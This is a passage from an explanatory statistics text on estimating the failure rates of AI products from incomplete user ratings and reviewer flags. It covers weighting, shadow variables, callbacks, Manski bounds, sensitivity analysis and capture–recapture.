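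Heckman's approach usually assumes that the unobserved influences follow a normal distribution. Even with that assumption, thumbs-up data provide only two counts for estimating three unknowns (the quality, the general willingness to respond and the correlation). *A Review of Statistical Methods for Handling Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) makes the more general point that even when a model's shape is fully specified, its unknowns can be identified only under further assumptions.

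Analysts often add a variable that affects whether people respond but not the outcome, a practice that *Nonparametric inference about mean functionals of nonignorable nonresponse data* (2021) traces back to Heckman. A company could create one by showing a larger rating prompt to a random half of its users. It would then have four counts, two for each prompt. If one correlation applies to both groups, there are also four unknowns, and the model has a solution. But the solution depends on the assumed normal distribution. Without that assumption, the company has to estimate five unknowns, the quality and four response rates, from four counts.

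A *pattern-mixture model*, which Roderick Little developed in the early 1990s, describes rated and unrated outputs separately and makes an explicit assumption about how they are related. This corresponds to the last column. Here the estimated share of sound outputs is 2 percentage points from the rated outputs plus 94% of the share of unrated outputs assumed to be sound. The analyst has to guess that share, but the model shows how much the estimate depends on it. If the guess is off by 10 points, the estimate is off by 9.4.

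*Inverse-probability weighting* counts each rated output several times, to represent similar outputs that nobody rated. If 4% of satisfied users respond, each thumbs-up counts as 25 outputs. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) explains such a weight as one count for the respondent and the rest (here 24) for the people the respondent represents. With 10,000 outputs, under the middle row, 200 thumbs-ups represent 5,000 sound outputs, and 400 thumbs-downs, at 12.5 each, represent 5,000 failures. Under the top row, the same ratings represent 8,000 sound outputs and 2,000 failures.

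Researchers working on recommender systems faced this problem long before chatbots had rating buttons. People mostly rate films they chose to watch, so the ratings are not a random sample of what everyone would think of every film. Morandi and Viswanathan call this research the closest precedent for their work on chatbot feedback. It includes weighted estimates and models that predict missing ratings from the observed ones. Clicks on adverts raise a similar problem, because a user who ignores an advert may have disliked it or never seen it. Bekker and Davis point out that an advert's position on the page affects whether people click.

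Analysts usually estimate the weights from recorded characteristics such as the topic of a conversation. This corrects for some topics getting more ratings than others, but not for dissatisfied users responding more often within a topic, which is the main concern with thumbs-up data.

Weights can also be very unstable. Bücker reanalysed 9,780 loan applications to a bank that could observe repayment only for the 41% it accepted. The bank had accepted just 6.5% of new customers, so a few accepted applicants had to represent many rejected ones, and the largest weight was 307. The roughly 4,000 accepted applications carried about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones. When the weights also depended on whether the customer repaid, as the published analysis of the data assumed, that number fell to 154. Chang and Wiens warn that decisions based on sharp thresholds make this worse, because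 some outcomes then have almost no chance of being observed.

### Why a good fit doesn't settle the matter

Analysts can't determine whether data are missing at random by comparing how well models fit. In *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved that for any model in which the chance of a blank depends on the missing value, another model fits the recorded data equally well but treats the blanks as missing at random.

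The proof splits any fitted model into three parts: how often each pattern of blanks occurs, what the recorded values look like within each pattern, and what the missing values look like given the recorded ones. Only the first two parts affect the fit, so an analyst can replace the third with a missing-at-random model's prediction without changing the fit.

The bottom row of the thumbs-up table is the missing-at-random counterpart of the other two, because in it unrated outputs have the same quality as rated ones. A million more ratings in the same proportions would not favour any of the three rows.

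Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a survey of 2,074 Slovenians, taken a month before the country's vote on independence in December 1990. Many people answered "don't know" to at least one question. The government counted staying at home as a "no", so the aim was to estimate the share of people who would both attend and vote for independence. An earlier analysis estimated this share at 88% to 89% by assuming the missing answers were missing at random, while a model without that assumption gave 78%. The actual result was 88.5%.

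Molenberghs and colleagues then fitted four more models in which answers were not missing at random. All four reproduced the recorded answers perfectly but gave widely different predictions for the missing ones. Their missing-at-random counterparts all gave 89.2%.

The paper treats this as evidence that missing at random is a sensible main assumption. It was clearly sensible for the Slovenian survey, but only the vote itself could confirm that. The same assumption would be absurd for a flag log, where every recorded verdict is a failure.

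### A check that users never see

If an analyst can't choose between models by how well they fit the data, they need another kind of information. One possibility is a *shadow variable*, which predicts quality but has no effect on who responds once quality is taken into account. *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* (Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng, 2015) gives the example of a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. Some teachers didn't return their assessments, possibly because of what they thought of the child. Every child also had a parent's report, which was probably related to the teacher's opinion but unlikely to affect whether a teacher with a given opinion returned the assessment.

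For an AI product, the shadow variable could be an automated check that runs on every output and whose result users never see. Suppose the 2% and 4% in the earlier example come from 10,000 outputs, with these results:

| | Passed the check | Failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| 200 outputs with a thumbs-up | 180 (90%) | 20 (10%) |
| 400 outputs with a thumbs-down | 120 (30%) | 280 (70%) |
| All 10,000 outputs | 7,800 (78%) | 2,200 (22%) |

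If the ratings are honest and the check is a valid shadow variable, 90% of all sound outputs pass it and so do 30% of all failures. Let q be the share of outputs that are sound. Then

0.9·q + 0.3·(1 − q) = 0.78

which gives q = 80%. If q had been 50%, only 60% of all outputs would have passed. This is essentially the Rogan–Gladen correction for an imperfect test, with users' ratings supplying the error rates of the check. It also agrees with the theorem for the two-valued case that Miao and colleagues present, in which five unknowns match five independent pieces of data.

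The check can be inaccurate, but it must not be better at catching the failures that users notice. Suppose half of the 2,000 failures are conspicuous and half are subtle. Users give a thumbs-down to 36% of the conspicuous failures and 4% of the subtle ones, and the check catches 95% and 45% respectively. Users still respond to 20% of all failures and the check still catches 70%. But 90% of the outputs with a thumbs-down now fail the check, because most of those outputs are conspicuous failures. This makes the check look more accurate than it is, so the calculation puts the failure rate at 15% instead of 20%. Many automated checks probably have this problem, since a crash is easy for both software and people to detect.

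Hiding the result is important too. Bücker proves that if a decision-maker selects cases with the best available prediction of the outcome, no characteristic that improves this prediction can be a valid shadow variable, because the decision-maker would already be using it to select cases. Of the 13 characteristics in the bank's data, none was both a good predictor of repayment and plausibly unrelated to the bank's decision. The same was true of all six characteristics in 1.8 million applications to the online lender Lending Club. A developer who sees test results before deciding what to review is in a similar position to these lenders, so those results are a poor choice of shadow variable.

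A check that barely predicts quality is nearly useless even if it is valid. If 62% of sound outputs and 58% of failures passed, an error of one percentage point in the overall pass rate would change the estimated quality by 25 points. The published analysis of the bank data, which relied on a characteristic with almost no predictive power, estimated that the odds of acceptance were about 939 times higher for a customer who would repay than for one who wouldn't. Bücker's recalculation gives a rough 95% range of 1.6 to 630,000 for this ratio.

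### Asking more than once

A second request to people who ignored the first can also provide information, and survey organisations often keep records of such attempts. Miao, Li and Sun (2021), in *A stableness of resistance model for nonresponse adjustment with callback data*, show why two requests are almost enough to determine the true rate of a yes-or-no outcome. The two requests supply four numbers, but there are five unknowns: the true rate and, for each request, the response rates of people whose outcome is yes and people whose outcome is no.

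Miao and colleagues close the gap by assuming *stableness of resistance*, meaning that the outcome has the same effect on willingness to respond at both requests, measured as an odds ratio. If 20% of dissatisfied users respond to a first request (odds of 1 to 4) and 2.5% of satisfied users do (1 to 39), the ratio is 9.75. The second request can get fewer responses overall, but its ratio must also be 9.75. Data from the survey cannot test this assumption.

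Suppose a company asks for ratings on 10,000 outputs and gets 200 thumbs-ups and 400 thumbs-downs. It asks those who didn't respond again and gets another 113 thumbs-ups and 200 thumbs-downs. Under the assumption, only a quality of about 80% fits these four counts.

The estimate is fragile, however, when so few people respond. If the second round brought 102 thumbs-ups instead of 113, the estimated quality would be 48%, and with 124 it would be 86%. Differences of that size easily arise by chance, so the method needs far more than 10,000 outputs at these response rates. The estimate is also sensitive to the assumption. If the angriest users had all answered the first request, the second might bring only 160 thumbs-downs, and the estimated quality would be 91% when the true figure was still 80%.

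The method has done well in at least one case where researchers knew the true figure. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2025) used a postal survey about the 2020 US presidential election. Over 85% of respondents said they had voted, while official turnout was 66.4% of eligible voters. Li and colleagues combined the record of repeated requests with census data, and report that their corrected estimates came very close to the official figure.

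Their data also show why it isn't enough to assume that people who never respond resemble those who respond late. Reported turnout was 87.9% after the first request and 81.9% after the second. For overall turnout to match the official figure, turnout among people who never responded must have been about 42%. Assuming they voted at the same rate as late responders would have brought the estimate closer to the official figure, but still left it much too high.

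About 48% of the people contacted for that survey eventually responded, while chatbot users rate only a few percent of answers at most. A company using this method would probably do better to follow up repeatedly with a small random group of users than to send everyone one more request.

### The Cisco study

Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco try to do without this extra information. They argue that a rough idea of how often users respond is enough to recover an AI system's quality from its ratings, and they tested this on data for which they could calculate the true quality.

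They took 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each prompt has four AI answers that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10. This gave them 20,000 interactions. They counted an answer as good if it scored at least 7, which made the true share of good answers 62.5%. They then grouped the prompts by topic and dropped those that fitted no group, leaving 10,232 interactions in 18 topics.

No real users rated the answers. For each topic, a simulator drew the response rate of satisfied users from between 2% and 12%, and made dissatisfied users between 1 and 10 times as likely to respond. About 16.7% of interactions received feedback, and all of it was honest. The researchers then hid the true scores and compared seven ways of estimating quality from the ratings:

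| Method | Estimated quality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the ratings | 26.2% | not given |
| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 37.9% | not given |
| Basic model: one response rate per topic | 36.4% | 33.1% to 39.5% |
| Two response rates (satisfied and dissatisfied), shared by all topics | 84.7% | 83.2% to 86.0% |
| Two response rates per topic, weak priors | 30.0% | 14.0% to 52.7% |
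| Two response rates per topic, informed priors | 54.8% | 37.6% to 72.0% |
| One quality and two response rates for the whole system | 37.1% | 18.7% to 58.6% |

A *prior* is an assumption, made before looking at the data, about which values are plausible. Under the informed model's priors, about 7% of satisfied users respond, and dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond. This model was the only method whose interval contained the true value. Its intervals also contained the true value in all 50 further runs with new response rates, but they were typically 40 percentage points wide.

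The comparison is good evidence against the simpler methods. Weighting by topic removed less than a third of the error, because it did not account for the difference between satisfied and dissatisfied users. The basic model has the same flaw and gives wrong estimates with high confidence. It is also the core of the method used in the earlier publication to correct 34% to 83%, which is a further reason to doubt that correction.

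The results also illustrate the theorem of Molenberghs and colleagues. The basic and informed models predicted the recorded feedback almost equally well on a standard measure, but their quality estimates differed by 18 percentage points.

The informed model's success is much less impressive than it looks, because its prior of 7% is exactly the middle of the simulator's range of 2% to 12%. About 4.4% of all interactions received a thumbs-up (26.2% of 16.7%). If 7% of satisfied users respond, then 4.4% / 7%, or 62%, of users must have been satisfied. This single division gives almost exactly the true quality. The same calculation would have given 87% with a prior of 5% and 44% with a prior of 10%.

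The model's own estimate was lower because its other prior reduced it. If dissatisfied users respond 2.5 times as often as satisfied ones, their response rate is 17.5%. Thumbs-downs made up about 12.3% of interactions, which would mean that 70% of the answers were bad. The two priors can't both be exactly right, so the model's estimate is a compromise between them. The 50 further runs don't remove the concern, since they all drew response rates from the same range.

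A company with real users would have to estimate the 7%. Morandi and Viswanathan say in their abstract that an operator can read both quantities off any feedback channel without knowing which answers were good. They later concede that a dashboard shows only the share of *all* interactions with a thumbs-up, and that converting this into a response rate among satisfied users means guessing how many were satisfied. They suggest assuming that about half were, so the operator would double the thumbs-up share to get the response rate of satisfied users and divide thumbs-downs by thumbs-ups to get the ratio.

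This procedure sets priors that imply a quality of 50%, whatever the counts are. With 2% thumbs-ups and 4% thumbs-downs, it gives a response rate of 4% and a ratio of 2, which is the middle row of the earlier table, where quality is 50%. If 90% of a product's answers are good, and 5% of satisfied and 30% of dissatisfied users respond, the dashboard shows 4.5% thumbs-ups and 3% thumbs-downs. The procedure then sets the response rates at 9% and 6%, which fit the counts exactly with a quality of 50%. Differences between topics could move the full model's estimate somewhat, but it would start from 50% for both good and bad products.

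Morandi and Viswanathan reply that this is not circular, because their priors are wide enough to allow any quality between 30% and 70%. But if the counts fit every value in that range, we can't tell from the data which is right. In the example of the 90% product, the true ratio of 6 is also nine times the value the procedure assumes, far outside the range that is plausible under their prior.

The model could still be useful to a company that had measured its users' response rates on answers of known quality. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend setting the priors once and keeping them for later versions of the product as long as the rating buttons stay the same. If careful checking had shown that 7% of satisfied users click thumbs-up, a later fall in thumbs-ups from 4.4% to 3.5% of interactions would suggest that quality had dropped from about 62% to 50%. The same fall would occur if quality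 had stayed the same and the share of satisfied users who click had dropped from 7% to 5.6%.

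## Bounds and sensitivity analysis

The Cisco model's estimate of quality depended on a guess about how often satisfied users respond. An analyst can instead calculate the failure rate for every response rate that seems plausible and report the whole range. A range is less precise than a single estimate, but it lets readers see how much of the result comes from the log and how much from assumptions.

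### The range with no assumptions

The economist Charles Manski has studied such ranges since the late 1980s. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, begins with a range that assumes nothing at all about the missing data. For the coding agent with 300 flags in 10,000 outputs, false flags removed, let r be the failure rate among the 9,700 unflagged outputs. Every flagged output failed, so

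p = 0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × r

The log contains no information about r, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Any failure rate p from 3% to 100% therefore fits the log.

The range is 97 percentage points wide because 97% of the outputs have no verdict. Manski shows that for any yes-or-no outcome, the width equals the share of cases with a missing outcome. If a team had verdicts on 9,500 of the 10,000 outputs, the range would be 5 points wide, no matter why the other 500 had none.

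### What each assumption adds

To narrow the range, the analyst has to assume something about the reviewers or the outputs.

| Assumption | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3% to 100% |
| Unflagged outputs fail no more often than flagged ones | 3% to 100% |
| Reviewers catch at least 25% of failures | 3% to 12% |
| Reviewers catch between 25% and 60% of failures | 5% to 12% |
| The same, and a second reviewer with a random share of the outputs flags 1.5% and catches 20% to 40% of failures | 5% to 7.5% |
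| Reviewers catch exactly 40% of failures | 7.5% |

The assumption in the second row does not narrow the range. All the flagged outputs failed, so it only limits r to at most 100%. In the earlier example where the log recorded what each reviewer examined, a similar assumption cut the top of the range from 26.3% to 7.9%.

Limits on the detection rate d help much more, because the failure rate p is the flag rate divided by d. If the flag rate is 3% and d is plausibly between 25% and 60%, then p is between 5% (3% / 0.6) and 12% (3% / 0.25). These limits on d roughly match many of the catch rates measured in experiments, though some were lower.

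If nobody had removed the false flags, the analyst would also need an upper limit on the false-flag rate. If reviewers wrongly flag at most 1% of sound outputs, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a failure rate of 3.4% to 12%, so uncertainty about false flags affects only the bottom of the range. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) uses the same approach for AI raters and recommends taking the limits from a separate validation study.

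The second reviewer helps for the same reason that extra judges did in the bail data. With random assignment, the true rate must lie in both reviewers' ranges, 5% to 12% and 3.75% to 7.5%. Comparing the ranges can also expose a mistake. If the company believed that the second reviewer caught 40% to 60% of failures, that reviewer's range would be 2.5% to 3.75%. This wouldn't overlap with the first reviewer's range, so at least one of the assumptions would have to be wrong.

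The narrowest range doesn't always affect the result when ranges are combined this way. In an example from Manski, three clinicians' patients have the same chance of survival, and the separate ranges for that chance are 40% to 70%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 100%. Together they leave 50% to 60%, which is set by the second and third ranges even though the first is the narrowest.

The last row of the table gives a single number, but few people would believe its assumption. Stronger assumptions can give more precise conclusions, but fewer people will have reason to believe them, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He recommends starting with assumptions that almost everyone accepts and adding stronger ones openly, so that people who disagree about the stronger ones can still agree on the wider range.

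### Three ways to describe the unknown

A *sensitivity analysis* recalculates an estimate as an untestable assumption varies over a stated range. The analyst must first choose a number to describe the assumption. For flag logs, there are three main candidates.

One is the detection rate itself. It suits evidence from experiments with known errors, which measure d directly.

Another is the failure rate among unflagged outputs, r, or a shift applied to it. The two descriptions are interchangeable:

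| Detection rate | Missed failures | Failure rate among unflagged outputs | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 2.1% | 5% |
| 40% | 450 | 4.6% | 7.5% |
| 25% | 900 | 9.3% | 12% |

Analysts of clinical trials use the shift when patients drop out. In the main analysis, they usually assume that data are missing at random, and fill in each missing score with a prediction based on similar patients who stayed. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* describes the next step for questionnaires in which patients rate their own health. The analyst assumes that the missing scores are on average δ points worse than predicted, and repeats the analysis for several values of δ. With a flag log, the missing-at-random assumption would predict that every unflagged output failed, so it makes more sense to start from r = 0 and shift upwards. Each additional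 point of r adds 0.97 points to p.

The remaining option is the *odds ratio*, which compares the odds that a failure gets a response with the odds that a sound output does. It doesn't work for the cleaned flag log because sound outputs never get a flag there, so the ratio is infinite. Any finite limit on the ratio would imply that all 9,700 unflagged outputs failed.

When users give both thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the odds ratio is more useful. In the earlier product, 2% of outputs got a thumbs-up and 4% a thumbs-down, so the odds of failure among rated outputs are 2 to 1. Dividing these odds by the odds ratio gives the odds of failure among unrated outputs, because the odds ratio between failure and being rated is the same whichever is treated as the outcome.

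| Odds ratio | Failure rate among unrated outputs | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 51% |
| 5 | 29% | 31% |
| 10 | 17% | 20% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 4% |

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) used this method to estimate how many people were infected when mostly those with symptoms got tested. A ratio of 1 means untested people are infected as often as tested people, and an infinite ratio means no untested people are infected.

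Two well-known models from causal inference also limit an odds ratio. Paul Rosenbaum's model limits how far the odds of selection can differ between two cases with identical records. Zhiqiang Tan's 2006 model limits how far the odds for one case can differ from the average odds for all cases with the same records. *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* (2026) notes that much of the recent literature builds on Tan's model.

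The same limit means different things in the two models. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 20% of dissatisfied users and 2.5% of satisfied users rate an answer. The two groups' odds of rating differ by a factor of 9.75, so the limit in Rosenbaum's model must be at least 9.75. But the odds for dissatisfied users are only 3.9 times the average odds, so a limit of 3.9 is enough in Tan's. A statement that a result "holds up to a factor of 4" is hard to interpret unless it names the model.

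A sensitivity analysis can also start from a method that uses extra information, such as a shadow variable, which predicts quality but shouldn't affect who responds. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) uses an AI model's assessment of each conversation as the shadow variable and lets the response rate depend on that assessment up to a stated limit. Raising the limit never narrows the resulting range.

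A simpler version works for the earlier example, in which an automated check passed 90% of sound outputs and 30% of failures. The estimated failure rate was 20%, assuming that unrated failures pass the check as often as failures with a thumbs-down. If the pass rate among all failures could be from 20% to 40%, the failure rate is between 17% and 24%. This range is much narrower than the ones based on ratings alone, but it still depends on a judgment about how often failures pass the check.

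### The point at which a conclusion fails

When people can't agree on a plausible range for d, the analyst can instead ask how low d would have to be to make a given conclusion false. That value is the conclusion's *breakdown point*.

Suppose a company says that its coding agent fails less than 5% of the time. With a flag rate of 3%, the claim is true only if 3% / d is below 5%, so d must be above 60%. This breakdown point is the flag rate divided by the claimed maximum, so a claim of under 10% requires d above 30%, and a claim of under 4% requires d above 75%. Sampling error changes these thresholds only slightly. If the true flag rate were 3.3%, near the top of its 95% interval, the claim of under 5% would require d above 66%.

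People caught fewer than 60% of errors in most of the experiments described earlier, so the claim that the failure rate is under 5% is doubtful. The claim that it is under 10% is more believable, but physicians checking AI-drafted messages caught only 25% to 35% of errors, which is about the detection rate at which that claim stops being true.

Clinical researchers call the same calculation a *tipping-point analysis*. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* describes it as inverting a bound, which means setting the end of the range to the value where the conclusion changes and solving for the unknown. In 2010 a US National Research Council panel on missing data in clinical trials recommended the adjustment by δ. The *Statistical analysis plan for the COMPARE trial*, a study of speech therapies for people with aphasia, uses this adjustment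 and commits the researchers in advance to calling the result equivocal if plausible values of δ could overturn it.

The rule still requires someone to decide which values are plausible. *A pragmatic workflow* suggests comparing the tipping point with the smallest difference that patients would care about, instead of using a fixed cutoff. For a flag log, the natural comparison is with measured detection rates for similar errors. It is better for a company to choose that comparison before it calculates the breakdown point, because afterwards it may be tempted to judge the required detection rate plausible.

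### Claims that one system is better

Suppose reviewers flag 3% of agent A's outputs and 2% of agent B's. B has the lower failure rate only if

2% / d(B) < 3% / d(A), or d(A) / d(B) < 1.5

B is better as long as reviewers are less than 1.5 times as likely to catch one of A's failures as one of B's. If they catch 60% of A's failures and 40% of B's, both agents fail 5% of the time. A gap of that size is quite possible. In Lijo's model of how long people spend checking, reviewers caught 83% of one agent's failures and 32% of another's, a ratio of 2.6, even though both agents failed 5% of the time. The only reason for the gap was that one agent's work was harder to check.

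Some trials also examine two unknowns this way. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes two-way tipping-point analyses planned for the evoke and evoke+ trials. These analyses test which combinations of assumptions about different patient groups would change the conclusion.

An analyst who limits the ratio of the two detection rates can sometimes rank the agents when limiting each rate separately would not. If each rate could be anywhere from 25% to 60%, A fails 5% to 12% of the time and B fails 3.3% to 8% of the time. Those ranges overlap, so the analyst can't tell which agent fails less often. But if the same people review both agents' work and the errors are of similar kinds, it may be reasonable to assume that d(A) is at most 1.25 times d(B). B's failure rate is then at most 83% of A's, even if neither failure rate is known.

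The same principle applies when two systems do identical tasks. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) compares classifiers on a fixed set of examples and bounds the difference between their scores before anyone has checked the answers. If two classifiers give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so that example can't affect which is more accurate. Suppose A and B agree on 9,600 of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Their failure rates can differ by at most 4 percentage points, and finding out which is more accurate requires checking at most the other 400 questions. Bounding each failure rate separately would miss this, because it allows the same answer to be right for A and wrong for B.

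The shortcut doesn't work for every score. Some scores penalise an error more if the system was confident, so two systems that give the same wrong answer can receive different penalties. Across 108 comparisons using a score of this type, Kuboyama found that even the best choice of answers to check would have required checking 56% to 57% of them on average.

### Bounds for prediction models

Researchers have recently extended these methods to models that predict an outcome for each case, such as whether a borrower will default. The unknown in this setting is how well a model would do on cases whose outcomes nobody observed.

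Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, limit the gap between unobserved and observed cases that look the same in the records. For cases with records x,

outcome rate for all = outcome rate where observed + share unobserved × gap

A gap of zero means the data are missing at random, and an unrestricted gap gives Manski's range. The analyst chooses limits between these extremes, for instance by assuming that borrowers who didn't get a loan would have defaulted at most twice as often as similar borrowers who did. Rambachan and colleagues prefer limiting the gap to limiting the odds of selection, because it is hard to judge how much unrecorded information influenced other people's past decisions. They also show that Rosenbaum's and Tan's models each imply particular limits on the gap.

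The paper applies the method to 372,346 personal loan applications from Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of which led to a loan. On those loans, a credit-scoring model had a mean squared error (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome) of 0.143. If applicants who didn't get a loan were between one and two times as likely to default as similar applicants who did, the error for all applications was between 0.138 and 0.182.

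The model was less accurate for poorer applicants, with an error of 0.169 for those below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. This difference might come from looking only at funded loans, but only if applicants without loans are at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. Below that threshold, the ranges for the two groups don't overlap. Nobody knows how the unfunded applicants would have repaid, so the study illustrates the method but can't confirm that its ranges contain the true errors.

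The average loss can be acceptable even when a few errors are extremely harmful, and those errors may be in unobserved cases. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) therefore bounds *conditional value-at-risk*, the average loss among the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. The method assumes that the odds of the outcome among unobserved cases are within a factor Γ of the odds among observed cases with the same records, and that every type of case has some chance of being observed.

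For a yes-or-no outcome, the analyst can calculate the model's loss for each outcome. To get the upper bound, the analyst assigns the outcome with the higher loss the highest probability that Γ allows in each unobserved case. The lower bound uses the lowest probability allowed. In one of Mansouri's examples, a model predicts a 20% chance of an event in every case. Half the outcomes are observed, and the event happened in a third of those. The odds of the event among observed cases are 1 to 2, so with Γ = 2 the odds among unobserved cases are between 1 to 4 and 1 to 1, and the probability is between 20% and 50%. The model's squared error is 0.64 when the event happens and 0.04 when it doesn't. Its average loss is between 0.20 and 0.29 over all cases, and between 0.36 and 0.54 over the worst half. The second range is twice as wide because the same difference in the number of events is averaged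 over half as many cases.

Mansouri tested the method on loans from the online lender LendingClub whose repayments were known. He hid about 55% of the outcomes in a way that matched Γ = 3, and repeated this 20 times. With Γ set to 3, the estimated ranges contained the true tail loss only 11 to 14 times out of 20, depending on the model and the size of the tail. After he widened the ranges to allow for estimation error, they contained it 19 or 20 times.

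Mansouri also used the method to compare pairs of models on their worst 5% of losses. With Γ = 3, it picked the better model in 37 of 60 comparisons and left the other 23 undecided. With Γ = 1, which treats the hidden outcomes as missing at random, it always picked a winner but was wrong in 16 of 120 comparisons across two tail sizes. This is good evidence that the ranges work when Γ is right, but Mansouri knew the right value because he had hidden the outcomes himself. When he set Γ below 2, the ranges never contained the true value without the widening.

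Hospitals face a slightly different problem when they train a model on their own patients and want to know how it would do nationally. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, avoid choosing a number like Γ. They assume that certain characteristics, such as income and disability, fully explain who ends up in the hospital's data. Some of these characteristics must have a known distribution in the national population, while for the rest only averages and variances are necessary. The upper bound on the national loss is the hospital's average loss after multiplying each patient's loss by two weights:

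- **A weight for the known characteristics.** It is large for patients whose characteristics are more common nationally than in the hospital.
- **A weight for the others.** It assumes that each unknown characteristic takes whatever value makes a patient like this one most common.

Liu and colleagues tested the bound on 255,612 participants in All of Us, a US health research programme, by simulating a biased selection of patients. The true loss was at or below the bound, within a small tolerance, in 97% of tasks, compared with 82% for the best alternative. This comparison somewhat favours the bound, because the alternatives try to estimate the loss itself and should sometimes be too low. The bound was also rarely far too high, which is more informative. In 95% of tasks it exceeded the true loss by no more than 0.17 on the logarithmic scale used.

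The method would not work on a flag log, because whether an output gets a flag depends on whether it failed, and the method doesn't allow selection to depend on the outcome. It could help a company that has carefully checked its agent's work for a group of volunteers and wants to know how the agent does for all its users.

### Whether the ranges are too wide to use

The usual objection to bounds and sensitivity analysis is that the ranges are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case analysis of survey nonresponse in 1954 but later concluded, according to Manski, that the resulting values were too large to be useful. *How many people are infected?* (2020), a study of COVID-19 in Austria, describes bounds based only on the accuracy of the tests as "pretty wide in applications". Liu and colleagues similarly complain that researchers choose the limits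 for sensitivity analysis ad hoc and often end up with very loose bounds.

For the coding agent, a range of "between 3% and 100%" is useless for most purposes. But the alternative is to choose an assumption because it gives a precise answer, which Manski calls the lure of incredible certitude. A narrower range is no better if nobody has a reason to believe the assumption behind it. The objection that the limits are ad hoc is stronger, and the best answer is to base them on measurements.

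Wide ranges can also be enough to correct a mistake. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) could give only a wide range for the number of people infected in Italy, but still showed that the death rate among infected people was substantially lower than reported, because the reported figure left out many infections.

A decision may not require a single estimate of the failure rate. Suppose a second check on every output would cost $2 per output and catch every failure the first reviewers missed, and each missed failure costs $40. If the failure rate is between 5% and 12%, between 2% and 9% of outputs contain a missed failure, at an average cost of $0.80 to $3.60 per output. Adding the check could waste up to $1.20 per output, while leaving it out could waste up to $1.60. Under *minimax regret*, a reasonable rule that Manski recommends, we would choose the option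 with the smaller worst possible waste, which here is adding the check.

The width of a range also shows what to measure next. Of the coding agent's 300 flags, 260 were for conspicuous failures and 40 for subtle ones. Suppose the company believes that reviewers catch 70% to 90% of the conspicuous failures and 5% to 20% of the subtle ones. Dividing each count by its limits gives 289 to 371 conspicuous failures and 200 to 800 subtle ones, for an overall failure rate of 4.9% to 11.7%. The company could then work out what different measurements would achieve:

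| What the company learns | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 4.9% to 11.7% |
| Reviewers catch exactly 80% of conspicuous failures | 5.3% to 11.3% |
| Reviewers catch 8% to 12% of subtle failures | 6.2% to 8.7% |

A rough measurement for subtle failures would narrow the range by almost two-thirds, while even a perfect measurement for conspicuous failures would barely narrow it, although they account for most of the flags.

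Mansouri uses the same reasoning to decide which individual outcomes to uncover. His method prioritizes cases whose outcomes are most uncertain and affect the loss most. In the LendingClub test, uncovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in that order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about tail loss, while uncovering the same number at random removed 16%.

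## Estimating missed errors from the overlap between reviewers

Estimated ranges for the failure rate are wide mainly because nobody knows what share of failures reviewers catch. If two people read the same outputs independently, the overlap between their flags gives some information about that share. Two readers who find mostly the same errors may have found nearly everything, or they may be good at noticing the same kinds of error and have missed the others.

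### Pólya's two proofreaders

The mathematician George Pólya described the basic method in a short article on proofreading in 1976. Readers A and B check the same text independently. A finds a errors, B finds b errors, and c errors are on both lists. Let N be the unknown total, and suppose A catches each error with probability d₁ and B with probability d₂. Then, approximately,

a = N·d₁, b = N·d₂ and c = N·d₁·d₂

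The last equation holds because the readers are independent, so B catches the same share of the errors A found as of all the others. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives

N = ab / c

Between them, the readers have found a + b − c different errors, so the number they both missed is

ab/c − (a + b − c) = (a − c)(b − c) / c

Suppose reviewer A finds 40 errors, reviewer B finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together the reviewers have found 46, so about 4 remain.

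We can use each reviewer's list to test the other reviewer, so we don't need to know beforehand how skilled either one is. B found 24 of A's 40 errors, so B seems to catch about 60% of errors. If B's 30 errors are 60% of the total, the total is 50. The earlier example, where two reviewers read separate random shares of the outputs, had two equations and three unknowns. When both reviewers read the same outputs, the overlap provides the third equation.

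Ecologists call this *capture–recapture*. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch another batch. If 60% of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about 60% of the population. Others applied the idea outside ecology before Pólya. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* notes that William Feller's probability textbook contains the same problem, and that demographers use a version from 1949 to estimate births and deaths.

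The formula works well when the readers are independent and there are many errors. Klazar (2026) proved in *Cardinalities in proofreading* that the estimate is then usually off by an amount comparable to the square root of the number of errors. For 725 errors and two readers who each catch 40%, the standard 95% margin of error is about 80 either way.

The formula fails when the two lists share no errors, because c is then zero. A common fix is Douglas Chapman's version, (a + 1)(b + 1)/(c + 1) − 1. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies it to a case where one reviewer found nothing and the other found 12 defects. The result is 12, which would mean that the two reviewers together missed nothing, but a reviewer who found nothing provides little evidence about how many defects there were.

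### Readers who miss the same errors

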